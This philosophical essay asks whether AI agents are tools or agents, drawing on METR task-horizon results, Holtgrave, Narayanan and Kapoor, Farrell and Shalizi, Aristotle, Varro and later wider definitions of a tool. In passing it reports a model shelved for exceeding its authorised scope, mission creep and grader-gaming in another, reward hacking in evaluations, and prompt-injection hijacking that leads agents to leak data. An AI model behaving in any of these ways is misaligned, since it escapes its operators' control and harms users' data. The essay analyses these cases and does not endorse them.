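METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

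A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks in the hours they take a human. People easily misread it as the length of time an agent can act by itself, which METR explicitly says it is not. Agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. A time horizon also doesn't mean that an agent is dependable on all shorter tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

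The time-horizon scale is also uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller gain than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

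A bigger limitation is that METR's original tasks are self-contained and well specified, with answers a computer can check, while ordinary work is messier. Naam compares the horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their internal use of AI. In those figures, AI succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty software.

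Part of the gap comes from how each side counts time. METR's human times are those of a capable newcomer, and someone who knows the field well might be up to ten times faster. That difference is too small to explain the gaps of 33 and 41 times that Naam finds, but the benchmark side of Naam's comparison is extrapolated from another index. Other evidence also points to a gap. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. When METR studied Anthropic from August to October 2026, it heard that research there advances mainly with AI assistance and not through fully autonomous contributions. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR saw signs that autonomous contributions could soon play a larger role.

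Whether the right figure is nine minutes or 16 hours matters a great deal for forecasting, but less for the concept of a tool. If the concept is strained because no person picks the steps, nine minutes of such work strains it too. The length does affect how far the person is still a user in the ordinary sense, since someone who has to come back every few minutes to correct the work is still taking part in it.

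### Choosing means and intermediate goals

In conventional programming, a person must specify every step. Varoquaux (2025), in *AI agents that use tools*, explains that an agent takes a goal and produces the steps itself. For example, the language model in Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral, cannot solve a complicated equation directly, so it writes a short program that calls numerical routines to find the answer. Developers did not have to write a rule matching this equation with those routines. During training, a system tries many sequences of subtasks and learns to favour those that end in success.

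*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* divides this choice of means into levels. In the simplest systems, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. A "router" picks between paths that a programmer has already written. In a multi-step agent, people still decide which functions exist, but the system decides which to use, when and how. At the highest level, the system writes and runs new code, so people no longer determine even which functions exist. Anyone can check the claim about means by reading an agent's log and looking for a person who specified the steps, and for multi-step agents there often isn't one.

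The same paper illustrates intermediate goals with a request for help writing a great conference paper about AI agents. An ideal agent would break this into finding highly cited papers from the conference, gathering information about agents and drafting an outline. That example is hypothetical, but METR's longer tasks provide actual evidence. A typical one is like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. METR does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could each solve a few. Nobody could list the intermediate goals of a task like debugging beforehand, so an agent that completes one must have set at least some of them along the way.

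The evidence is weaker for work that includes deciding what is worth doing. For the November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that training by trial and error works best when a computer can check the result, and no computer can quickly check whether a research direction was a good choice. However, these findings concern the quality of the models' choices, and a model that designs a useless evaluation has still chosen something to measure.

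### Do agents use tools?

Engineers use "tools" to mean the software an agent calls, which puts the agent in the carpenter's role as the user of tools. One could make the quick argument that the agent is therefore not a tool, because engineers treat it as they would a carpenter, and a carpenter is not a tool.

The argument relies too much on the word "tool". As Varoquaux observes, people have always built complex computer systems from routines that each do a specific job. A spreadsheet calls such routines whenever it adds up a column, but nobody concludes that it uses tools. The engineering sense of the word is also too broad. Varoquaux mentions that an agent may get information by asking a human. If everything an agent called on were its tool in the ordinary sense, that human would be a tool too.

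An AI system can also be a user and be used at the same time. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes a chatbot that passes a medical question to a specialist agent. The chatbot is the specialist's user, and the person who typed the question is the chatbot's user.

The agent still differs from the spreadsheet. A programmer fixed which routine the spreadsheet runs and when, whereas the agent's model selects the routine and its inputs. Chalmers would advise restating the engineers' usage without the disputed word. It then becomes "the model selects which program runs", which is the claim that the system chooses its means. The usage reflects that fact but is not further evidence that agents have stopped being tools.

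### Going beyond what the operator authorised

In September 2026, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI has since released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The blogger thezvi writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that it is brilliant at hard problems but poor at working out what the user wanted, so "mission creep" is common. This is one commentator's judgement, which is weaker evidence than a test.

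Evaluators have also had to plan for reward hacks, in which an agent gets a high score without doing the task as intended. METR searches its test runs for signs of this, and several human reviewers check the suspicious runs before METR publishes a figure.

An unauthorised act doesn't by itself show that a system acts on its own. A car whose brakes fail does something its driver never authorised, but it is still only a faulty machine. Hijacking doesn't show that a system acts on its own either. Li and colleagues describe attacks in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads, so that the agent sends out private data or installs software. The operator did not authorise this, but the attacker directed it, much as a burglar might use the owner's crowbar.

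AI systems strain the concept of a tool when they take a step because it helps with the assigned task, although nobody directed or permitted it. The tests of GPT-6.1 Astra seem to be an example, since the complaint was about the model's scope and not about a breakdown or an outside attacker. But the short public description also fits a model that misunderstood where its authorised scope ended. The case is good evidence that such behaviour occurs and that a developer took it seriously enough to hold back a product, but poor evidence of how often the behaviour would occur in ordinary use.

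Some of this follows from letting a system choose its means. Someone who tells an agent to book a cheap flight has probably not said whether it may buy a non-refundable ticket, so they have not specifically authorised either choice. An agent that ignores a prohibition is a much clearer case than one that decides a question nobody thought to settle, whoever is responsible for the result.

### Choosing final goals

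Evidence that AI systems choose their own final goals is missing, and the definitions of agents do not include choosing them. Li and colleagues define agents as pursuing "user-specified goals", and *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* describes what an agent does "given a goal". Even the agent whose user is only an observer starts from that user's request. In multi-agent systems, one agent may get its goal from another, but in the medical example the chatbot got the question from a person.

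METR gives an agent a task and measures whether it succeeds, so an agent could pass every test without ever choosing an end for itself. Better performance on longer tasks is evidence only about how the agent chooses means and intermediate goals.

Systems that pursue something nobody wanted seem to strain the concept of a tool the most. thezvi writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly, which may not be what the user intended. One could describe high grades as the system's own final goal, but a goal that nobody intended is not necessarily one that the system chose. If training rewarded high grades, that explains why the model pursues them, just as breeding, rather than any decision by the dog, explains why a retriever chases balls.

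The evidence would be more convincing if an agent took up a project without being asked, kept to it through unrelated tasks and contrary instructions, and did so in a way its training did not readily explain. Even then, people might disagree about whether the agent had chosen the project or merely come to have it. The same problem arises with humans, who did not choose to want food or company.

This gap in the evidence affects Harari's comparison with a knife, because a knife that decided by itself between cutting salad and committing murder would be choosing its final goals, and nobody has shown that AI does this. The comparison with a bank's lending system is easier to defend, because the bank sets the goal of getting loans repaid and the system sorts applicants to meet that goal.

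## Is the mismatch real, or only a lack of know-how?

Some people accept that an AI system sorts loan applicants or picks its own steps but still think the ordinary concept of a tool fits it. They keep the concept unchanged and explain why AI only seems not to fit. David Holtgrave, who teaches philosophy at the University of Halle-Wittenberg, gives a detailed explanation of this kind in *An Agent or a Tool?* (2025). Holtgrave argues that people see an agent in a device when they do not yet know how to use it.

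### The toaster and the robot-painter

Holtgrave begins with a fan of the musician Nick Cave who had ChatGPT write lyrics in Cave's style. Cave called the result a travesty, arguing that songs come out of suffering and algorithms do not feel. Critics like Cave treat the AI as a writer and then object that it lacks what a writer needs. Holtgrave assumes that somebody could define a weaker, nonhuman sort of agency that AI has, but asks whether anyone needs the notion when a person was also involved. If "the person did it" describes the event at least as well, we gain nothing by adding a second agent.

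He then compares several cases in which things interact to produce something:

- A painter paints a picture with a brush. Only the painter does anything, so there is one agent.
- Two painters work on one picture. Both are agents, in the same full sense.
- The painter puts bread in a toaster. One could define agency so weakly that the toaster has it, but "the painter toasted the bread" leaves nothing out.

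Next, the painter buys a robot that paints to order. It draws a single line as asked, but the more complicated the picture, the further the result is from what the painter had in mind. The painter learns to give more detailed, step-by-step commands, and eventually knows how to get a result and what results to expect. A bystander who has seen the robot at work finds the painting in a gallery and tells a friend that a robot really made it. They confront the artist, who sees no sense in the charge, because for a painter, doing something oneself has always meant doing it with the tools painters use.

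Holtgrave thinks the bystanders would have to agree with the artist if they knew the robot equally well. They would judge how the artist had painted with it and attribute any flaw to the artist's mistake. The robot seemed to be a second agent only because they didn't know how to use it. When a device fails to do what I want, Holtgrave writes, this "does not necessarily mean that it does what it wants". If someone burns their hair with a toaster, for example, mentioning what the toaster wanted explains nothing.

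### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is the strategy of predicting what a thing will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. A chess player who cannot follow a program's calculations can still guess its next move by assuming that it wants to win and has noticed the threat to its queen. Holtgrave thinks people typically take this stance when they face a black box or lack the practical knowledge to use something properly. He accepts that the stance helps with prediction but thinks it gives a good explanation only to people who don't know better.

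Dennett himself drew a different conclusion. In *The Intentional Stance*, he imagined Martians who could predict everything people do from physics alone, without needing to mention beliefs, and argued that they would still miss something real. They could calculate every movement of a stockbroker placing an order, for example, without seeing that different movements would have placed the same order. If Dennett is right, someone can know exactly how a thing works and still have good reason to describe it in terms of goals. A programmer who has used a coding agent for months may still predict it best by assuming that it is trying to get the tests to pass.

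### AI's place among other tools

Holtgrave also needs a positive reason to call AI a tool, and he takes it from Heidegger's idea that a tool belongs to a setting of related things and tasks. In his view, whether it makes sense to ask what a thing is for depends on its place in such a setting. Having a shape and a weight is not enough, since a flower has both and is not for anything. Use doesn't decide it either, because an unused hammer is already for hammering, and people also open beer bottles with hammers, which is not what hammers are for.

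According to Holtgrave, people find it hard to see AI as a tool because they look at its inner processes in isolation or don't know the work it is part of. In medicine, for example, AI systems produce diagnoses that doctors use to choose treatments.

This is a reason to count AI as a tool, but not a reason to deny that it is an agent. A labourer also has a place in the work of a building site, and Holtgrave, who raises this case himself, accepts that a labourer may be both an agent and a tool. (He adds in a note that Heidegger would have disagreed, because Heidegger thought people exist in a different way from objects.) Holtgrave therefore has to rely on the argument about practical knowledge to show that AI is merely a tool.

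### Can users master a system that chooses its own steps?

Holtgrave concedes that expecting anyone to know an AI system the way the painter knows the robot may be speculative, but he thinks ruling this out is equally speculative. Researchers are making some progress explaining what happens inside AI models. Users may not need those explanations, since a photographer can learn by trial and error what a camera will do without knowing the physics.

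The comparison with a camera suits image generators and chatbots fairly well, because people get better at prompting them, but it suits AI agents less well. The painter gained control by giving more detailed commands, which left the robot fewer decisions. A user who gives an agent one request and then only watches has left nearly all the decisions to the agent. With practice, that user may learn to predict the result very well, but predicting a result is different from choosing how to reach it. An editor who has worked with a columnist for twenty years may be able to guess most of next week's column, though the columnist still writes it. Likewise, the bystander in the gallery may have been right that the robot did most of the work, even if the painter deserves the credit for the picture.

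AI systems often give different outputs for the same input, and Holtgrave replies that chance does not require a second agent. The Dadaists, for example, deliberately used chance to make art. This is a good answer to anyone who infers agency from unpredictability alone. But much of the variation in what an agent does comes from its response to what it finds, rather than from chance. If a coding agent drops one repair and tries another because a test failed, the user did not make that selection, even if they knew how likely it was.

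AI can also surprise skilled users. The podcast host Robert Wiblin recounts that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" one October and two months later called them "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession". This is weak evidence that AI has agency, since Karpathy changed his opinion of how good the products were but still called them "tools". It does suggest that mastery may not last. The painter had one robot and plenty of time, whereas people who use AI keep getting new models, and some of what they learned about the old ones stops being true.

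Some systems may also be too inconsistent to master. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper by Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and others that proposes a broader way of evaluating AI agents. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability has lagged. If an agent is usually right but inconsistent, a user can learn how often it succeeds and still not know whether it will succeed this time.

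GPT-6.1 Astra is a harder case for Holtgrave. OpenAI shelved the model because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests. OpenAI presumably had more practice with it than anyone else, so Holtgrave would have to say that even OpenAI lacked practical knowledge of it. That may be true, but "lack of practical knowledge" would then mean little more than that the result was unwelcome.

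The GPT-6.1 Astra case also shows a structural weakness in Holtgrave's argument. When an AI system does what its user intended, he thinks nobody needs to call it an agent. When it does something else, he thinks people call it an agent out of ignorance. By this reasoning, nothing a system did could count as evidence of agency. In a note, he says that much of his argument also applies to artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, because it is about when to attribute agency, not what agency is. A system that had run a company for ten years on one instruction would then still be a tool, whether or not its owner had mastered it.

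### Human assistants and sheepdogs

The painter could have hired an apprentice instead of buying a robot. For centuries, painters with large workshops hired assistants, learned what they could trust each one to paint, and sold the results under their own names. The assistants were still agents, however well the painters knew them. Anyone who argues that practical knowledge removes the need to speak of a robot's agency has to explain why it doesn't also remove the need to speak of an apprentice's.

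Holtgrave answers this with the example of the labourer. He says that if a construction fails, it is implausible to blame the managers' lack of practical knowledge about how to use the labourer. But sometimes that is the right explanation, for instance when a manager puts an untrained person in charge of a crane. The wording of his principle gives him a better answer. The principle covers cases where two candidates are agents in different senses, and it excludes the one that is an agent only in the weaker sense. An apprentice is an agent in the same full sense as the painter, so the principle does not apply.

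This exempts people, but we must then already know that AI is an agent only in a weaker sense before the argument can start. Holtgrave thinks this is obvious, because human agency involves intention, autonomy and responsibility, and it would be wild to attribute all of that to current AI. But then this contrast with people, not know-how, separates the robot from the apprentice.

The principle also gives an odd result for sheepdogs. A dog is presumably an agent in a weaker sense than a shepherd, so the principle implies that the better a shepherd knows the dog, the less reason there is to call it an agent. Yet an experienced shepherd is best placed to say how much of the herding the dog does by itself, so knowing a thing well sometimes gives people more reason to think that it acts.

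The argument does lead to good advice about failures. Someone who gets a bad result from an AI system should check their own request before concluding that the system was pursuing a different goal.

### Does an agent need forethought and intention?

Margaryan says more directly what AI lacks. She distinguishes three ways people frame AI. The first treats AI as a competitor that takes over from people, and she places Harari here. The second treats it as a collaborator, with both people and machines having agency. She rejects both framings, and against the second she cites critics who hold that only agents of similar status can collaborate. She favours the third, which she calls "human-at-the-helm", in which AI is a tool that a person uses to reach an outcome they have chosen.

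Margaryan bases her choice on a definition of an agent. She argues that an agent acts with forethought, intentionality, self-reactiveness and self-reflexivity, and that machines cannot currently do so. Self-reactiveness means keeping one's conduct on course while carrying out a plan, and self-reflexivity means examining one's own thoughts and aims. Her list closely matches the psychologist Albert Bandura's description of human agency.

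An obvious objection is that Margaryan settles the matter by choosing a demanding definition of an agent. A list of what is distinctive about human action will exclude nearly everything that is not human. A spider does not examine its aims as it builds a web, but it seems to be doing something in a way that a hammer never does. Harari could accept that AI is not an agent in Margaryan's sense and still consistently say that it makes decisions people used to make.

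It is also unclear whether AI systems lack everything on the list. An agent that drafts a plan and changes it when it meets an obstacle shows something like forethought and self-reactiveness. Margaryan could reply that only a conscious being, or one that understands what it is doing, really has these capacities. That may be right, but this claim about minds needs its own argument, which her short article does not contain.

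Margaryan has reasons for her definition, however. She worries that people who talk about the agency of machines will overlook whoever designs and controls them, and she thinks that the way people talk about AI influences how they build and regulate it. Conceptual engineers would accept these as reasons for using "agent" strictly, but these reasons do not show that AI fails to act in some broader sense. She also writes that AI "should remain firmly under human control", and a person can agree with that while doubting that every system is under such control.

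### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case against treating AI as something like a separate species. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They view AI as a tool that people can and should remain in control of. They offer this view as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation.

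Narayanan and Kapoor reject a fairly specific claim about agency, "the notion of AI itself as an agent in determining its future". In their view, people and institutions decide how AI develops and spreads, and the technology does not determine this by itself. Someone could agree and also believe that a coding agent chooses its own steps.

Their view of control depends on a distinction between capability and power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to become more capable indefinitely, but think people can keep capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power. They do not want a person to approve every action. In most settings, they argue, the person would become a rubber stamp, or competitors who skipped the check would win. They prefer methods that leave the system to work:

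- People audit the system before and during its use, and monitor it so that they can step in when it behaves unexpectedly.
- Circuit breakers stop it when it passes a preset safety limit.
- It gets access only to what its task requires, which engineers call the principle of least privilege.
- Designers make its actions reversible where they can.

For Narayanan and Kapoor, AI can be a tool even if nobody directs its steps, provided that people can limit and stop it. This puts them closer to those who drop the claim that tools do not act on their own than to Holtgrave, who tries to show that the user is the only agent. But this kind of control does little to distinguish tools from agents. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that access controls already keep employees away from confidential data their jobs don't require. A cashier is still an agent even though the bank can audit the cashier, limit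 what the cashier may pay out and reverse mistaken payments.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor clarified that they meant people should treat AI as they treat other powerful general-purpose technologies. They were not sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. They argued that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, so a system could not remove them by improving its own design. In a note, they acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems in a repeating cycle. METR's study of Anthropic suggests that this had not happened there by autumn 2026.

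A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* reads one of Narayanan's interviews as suggesting that he doesn't expect AI to stay tool-like for good. According to the commenter, Narayanan would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. OpenClaw looks like the type of product he had in mind, though the risk of hijacking makes it debatable whether it works out of the box.

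In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens objects to the word "normal". She thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but that AI might transform what it means to be human more than any other technology has. Even if she is right, that would not make AI an agent, since writing also changed human life profoundly without being one.

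### Large models as cultural and social technologies

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) deny more explicitly that the large models behind chatbots and image generators are agents. Their *Science* paper, *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, describes these models as a new way for people to use information that others have accumulated, and compares them with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. A market price compresses a lot of detail about production into one number that buyers and sellers can use. A language model similarly compresses a large body of text, which users can then summarise or rearrange. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier applicants and the many people who rated the model's answers.

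Farrell and colleagues say that agents can perceive and act on a changing world, build new models of it, revise those models as evidence comes in and design novel goals. They think large models are fundamentally different, and that more data and computing power won't change this. In their view, people mistake chatbots for agents because human beings have always passed on information through stories about invented characters, and they call chatbots the successors to Hercules, Anansi and Peter Rabbit. They allow that an artificial system could one day have the abilities of an agent.

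The comparison with markets may support the view that there is no mismatch better than the robot-painter does. Nobody directs prices across a whole economy, or knows how to steer them as the painter steers the robot. Prices still surprise experts, yet few people conclude that the market is literally an agent. Undirected and surprising results are therefore not enough for agency, however much anyone knows. But the comparison gives little support for calling AI a "tool", since a market has participants but no particular user.

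A large model is also only one part of an AI agent. The complete system can read the files in a code repository, change them, run tests and revise its approach when a test fails. It does some of what Farrell and colleagues list as the work of agents, at least in a limited setting. The clearest thing on their list that it does not do is design novel goals, if these must be final goals.

Cosma Shalizi, one of the paper's four authors, repeated its position in a blog post of April 2025, calling language models "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval". He and Farrell restated it in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, where they call it a category error to think of large models as "self-motivated agents in the making". They also write that markets and bureaucracies, like existing AI, have nothing one could reasonably call intentionality,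 although people have regularly talked about them as if they did.

Farrell and Shalizi illustrate the difference with a comparison by Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein. An official who meets an unusual case uses it to refine their understanding of the policy, whereas an algorithm applies the boundary it learned in training, perhaps with misplaced confidence. Farrell and Shalizi think language models are not fundamentally different from such algorithms, and note that developers update the largest models only at long intervals. This is a fair point about the model itself, which doesn't change between updates, but it is less clearly true of an agent that records an unusual case in its notes and handles the next one differently.

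Farrell and Shalizi's phrase "self-motivated" also sets a high standard. On present evidence, they are right that large models don't meet it. But a lending system does not need motives of its own to sort applicants, and a coding agent does not need them to choose its next step. They complain that the AI "agents" that the Trump administration's cost-cutting project DOGE used for open-ended tasks often did very bad work, but a system can do bad work and still be an agent.

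## Can the definition of a tool be widened, and at what cost?

Supporters of widening the definition give up the idea that tools never act on their own. Greek and Roman writers did not assume this, and applied their words for "instrument" to things that act, including people.

### Living instruments in Aristotle and Varro

In *Politics*, Aristotle argues that running a household, like any craft, requires instruments, some lifeless and others living. A ship's pilot has a lifeless instrument in the rudder and a living one in the look-out man, because in the crafts "the servant is a kind of instrument". Aristotle considers a slave a living instrument too, but one that the master owns.

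Aristotle then imagines instruments that could do their own work, "obeying or anticipating the will of others". His examples are the statues of Daedalus, which moved in legend, and the tripods the god Hephaestus built, which rolled into the gods' assembly on their own. If shuttles wove and plectrums played the lyre by themselves, he writes, master craftsmen would not need servants and masters would not need slaves. He may have meant this as a fantasy, implying that slavery would never end, or as something people might one day build. *Did the Greeks Believe in Their Robots?*, a journal article on ancient automata, argues for the more literal reading, partly because Aristotle elsewhere compared a developing embryo to an automatic puppet theatre that keeps moving once someone starts it. On either reading, Aristotle counts a shuttle that weaves by itself as an instrument.

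The passage also deals with an apparent difficulty in calling AI agents tools, which is that they use tools themselves. In the translation in *Did the Greeks Believe in Their Robots?*, Aristotle describes an assistant as "a tool in the place of tools". By the same logic, a steersman, who uses the rudder and the look-out, would be a living instrument of the ship's owner. On this view, a person or thing can use instruments and still be one. Dron's "metatool" is much the same idea.

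In Varro's *De Re Rustica*, a Roman handbook on farming from the first century BC, a speaker reports that some people divide the instruments of agriculture into the articulate (servants), the inarticulate (draught animals) and the mute (wagons and similar implements). English writers often translate the Latin for the first kind, *instrumentum vocale*, as "speaking tool". Varro discusses watchdogs between oxen and baskets, and hired freemen in the same chapter as slaves.

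These ancient words do not match "tool" exactly. *Instrumentum* can mean equipment in general, and Aristotle's *organon* also covers the organs of the body. Aristotle said that people commonly used the word "instruments" for things that make something else, as a shuttle makes cloth. In his view a slave served daily life instead, like a bed or a garment, so calling slaves instruments stretched the common word. The stretch was not due to slaves being alive, since he treated beds the same way.

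Even so, the precedent helps supporters of widening respond to Strawson's complaint that a redefinition changes the subject. They can reply that a concept close to "tool" once covered things that act, so "tool" need not be restricted to passive things. But Aristotle's concept also included people, and supporters then have to explain how they would widen "tool" that far without doing the same.

### Four wider definitions

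Modern writers have widened the concept of a tool in different ways, and not all of them were trying to define the word. Comparing their proposals requires stating each as a set of conditions.

In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, the law professor Frank Fagan (2026) considers who should own software that no longer has an identifiable owner. To answer this, he defines an autonomous tool as a device that does something useful, originates with human beings and works without oversight. One of his examples is a newsletter whose software collects stories from the web, emails them to subscribers and takes the payments, with no person involved. Algorithms created by other algorithms also count, because the chain of creation still leads back to a person.

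Ober and Tasioulas (2024), in *AI Ethics with Aristotle*, recommend that people understand, develop and deploy AI systems as "intelligent tools". They accept that such systems are autonomous in the minimal sense that, beyond a certain point, they need no human guidance, and neither their designers nor the people who deploy them can fully control or predict the results. On their account, people use an intelligent tool only after deciding which ends are worth pursuing and which means are morally acceptable. Ober and Tasioulas add that people could not morally use a machine with human-like reason as a tool.

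The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), argues that people fully own robots and determine their goals, directly or through design. On slides for the *Ethics panel* at IJCAI, an AI conference, she used the milder phrase "servants we own". *Robots Should Be Slaves* defines a robot as any artificial entity in the real world that turns perception into action. This includes a digital assistant that listens and talks, which she calls "an agent, an actor" in the same passage. For Bryson, then, something that acts can still be an instrument that people own, unless it is a moral subject, meaning something that people ought to consider for its own sake.

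A minimal definition requires only use, so a tool is anything someone uses for ends other than its own. Aristotle comes close to this definition in his remark about servants in the crafts.

### Six test cases

The table applies these definitions to six cases. The verdicts on honeybees in Fagan's column are his own. The others come from applying the definitions' conditions, and several are debatable.

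| Case | Fagan: useful, of human origin, without oversight | Ober and Tasioulas: used for ends and within limits that people have set | Bryson: an owned artefact that acts and is not a moral subject | Bare definition: anything used for another's ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wild honeybee | No | No | No | If someone relies on it |
| Farmed honeybee | A tool, but not an autonomous one | Probably | No | Yes |
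| Guard dog | Doubtful | Probably | No | Yes |
| Hired courier | No | No | No | Yes |
| Company | Rarely | Unclear | By the wording, yes | Yes |
| AI agent | Yes, if nobody oversees it | Yes, within the limits | Yes | Yes |

Fagan's reasons for treating wild and farmed honeybees differently are not quite consistent. A wild bee pollinates flowers without supervision, but no human made it, so it is not an autonomous tool. A farmed bee "becomes a tool" when a person puts it to work, but he says it is not an autonomous one because beekeeping takes oversight. Yet humans did not make the farmed bee either. Human origin must therefore be a condition only for being an autonomous tool, not for being a tool in general. Fagan does not state the conditions for being a tool in general, though his remark about the farmed bee suggests that direction by a person is enough.

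Roman lawyers had a clearer rule. As Sáry explains in *Bees, Honey, and Honey Wine in the Roman Legal Sources*, wild bees belonged to nobody until someone enclosed them in a hive. The keeper then owned them for as long as they kept their habit of returning, and the lawyers counted hives and bees as part of the land's equipment. A swarm that flew off for good presumably stopped being equipment, although the bees themselves had not changed. The bare definition works similarly, but it would also count wild bees as tools if a fruit grower relied on them.

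The guard dog is a difficult case for Fagan because breeders have shaped dogs for thousands of years. If breeding counts as human origin, a dog that patrols a yard alone at night is an autonomous tool, though calling a dog a device sounds odd. The dog also seems to meet Ober and Tasioulas's conditions, since its owner decides its purpose and where it may go, and it does not reason as a human does.

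A customer uses a courier to get a parcel across town. The courier picks the route and may care about the wages but not the parcel. The bare definition makes the courier a tool, which is as clear a mistake as calling the carpenter one. Kant's rule against treating people *merely* as means allows us to hire them, so we can say that a customer uses a courier's services without calling the courier a tool. Fagan says that an autonomous tool originates in "human conception". He certainly does not intend to include couriers, but the phrase also fits them if "conception" is read biologically.

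Ober and Tasioulas don't count the courier as a tool because a courier can reason about which ends are worth pursuing. But they write that we could not *morally* use a machine with human-like reason as a tool, even if we had the power to. That condition concerns what people may do, so an enslaved courier would still be a tool, though making someone a tool would be wrong. To exclude people from the concept altogether, they would have to put the moral rule into the definition.

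Bryson's conditions for a robot also seem to fit companies, which she surely did not intend. People create a company, shareholders own it, it gathers information and acts on it, and it presumably feels nothing. An ordinary company fails Fagan's test because people oversee it. Delaware law, for instance, requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons. But Fagan describes how a limited liability company might agree to follow a piece of software and then lose its last member. Such a company could meet all his conditions, though he thinks the law probably prohibits companies without human managers.

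An AI agent fits Ober and Tasioulas's account of an intelligent tool only on a generous reading. If people must settle all the means beforehand, an agent that makes its own plan is not one. But Ober and Tasioulas also write that people set "the frame" for pursuing an end, and an agent can choose steps inside a frame. On this reading, an agent would stop working as an intelligent tool when it left the frame, as GPT-6.1 Astra seems to have done in OpenAI's tests. Aristotle's theory is stricter. As they describe it, the master chose the path as well as the goal, so a coding agent that abandons one repair and tries another is doing part of the master's job.

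### Must a tool be an artefact, or have no interests?

The bare definition needs another condition to exclude the courier. Requiring a tool to be an artefact would exclude the courier, the dog and the bees. Galluzzo (2024), in *Automatic Puppets, Toy Carts, and Robots*, gives a possible reason why origin matters. On his reading of Aristotle, an artefact's purpose depends on the interests and ends of its creator, so even an automaton, unlike a living thing, has no purpose of its own.

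However, the artefact condition has serious problems. It would exclude a stone that someone uses as a hammer, and researchers would have to find another name for most animal tool use. It also fails to exclude companies, since people make those on purpose. Worst, it fails to exclude cloned human beings. A laboratory might make a clone on purpose, perhaps to work on a farm, but the clone might still want to be a musician and would not be a tool. An artefact's maker can decide what it is for, but the artefact may still have purposes of its own.

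Requiring a tool to have no interests of its own works better. A thing has interests in this sense if events can be good or bad for it. A chess program selects moves that avoid losing, but losing is not bad for the program. The condition excludes the courier and the dog, and keeps the stone, the thermostat and, on the usual view, the AI agent. It does what the artefact condition was supposed to do, without excluding things that nobody made. Bees remain doubtful because people disagree about whether anything is good or bad for an insect. Companies are also doubtful, because "the interests of the company" may only be the interests of the people involved.

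The drawback of a wider definition is that nobody can be sure whether something is a tool without knowing whether it has interests. That is easy to judge for a hammer but may become hard for AI. In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, Bryson argues that nobody could settle the matter for AI by discovery, because societies construct both their ethical systems and their machines, and so have to decide what place AI should have. She concludes that we are "obliged not to build AI we are obliged to".

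She argues more directly for the same policy on her blog. In a 2016 update to *clones should not be slaves*, Bryson (2015) responds to someone who thought "robot" and "slave" were too demeaning for a sentient machine. She agrees that people should not own moral subjects. But she says that, as a matter of politics and economics, we will own whatever we manufacture. We should therefore not manufacture moral subjects. This still allows plenty of intelligent machines, because in her view simply connecting perception to action does not make something a moral subject.

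People may not own everything they manufacture, since a legislature could exempt machines with interests. Even without such an exemption, the argument is only a guide to what builders should avoid. They might fail to avoid it, and then the system would never have been a tool under this definition, even if its owners called it one.

Owners also have a motive to decide the question in their own favour. Aristotle claimed that some people were slaves by nature because they could not deliberate and so needed a master to direct them. Yet he admitted that observers could not tell these people from anyone else. Enslaved people spoke, felt pleasure and pain, and carried out complicated tasks. Ober and Tasioulas think he kept the theory partly because he believed a just community needed living instruments to do the work that would otherwise keep its citizens from developing virtue. A company whose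 products are acceptable only if AI has no interests has a similar motive, though this is not evidence that its AI has interests.

### Which inferences the wider definition gives up

With the condition about interests added, a tool is anything without interests of its own that someone uses to reach an end. This definition covers hammers, stones, dishwashers and current AI agents, assuming they have no interests, and leaves out couriers and dogs. Supporters of widening the concept could reasonably adopt it, but people could then infer less from hearing that something is a tool.

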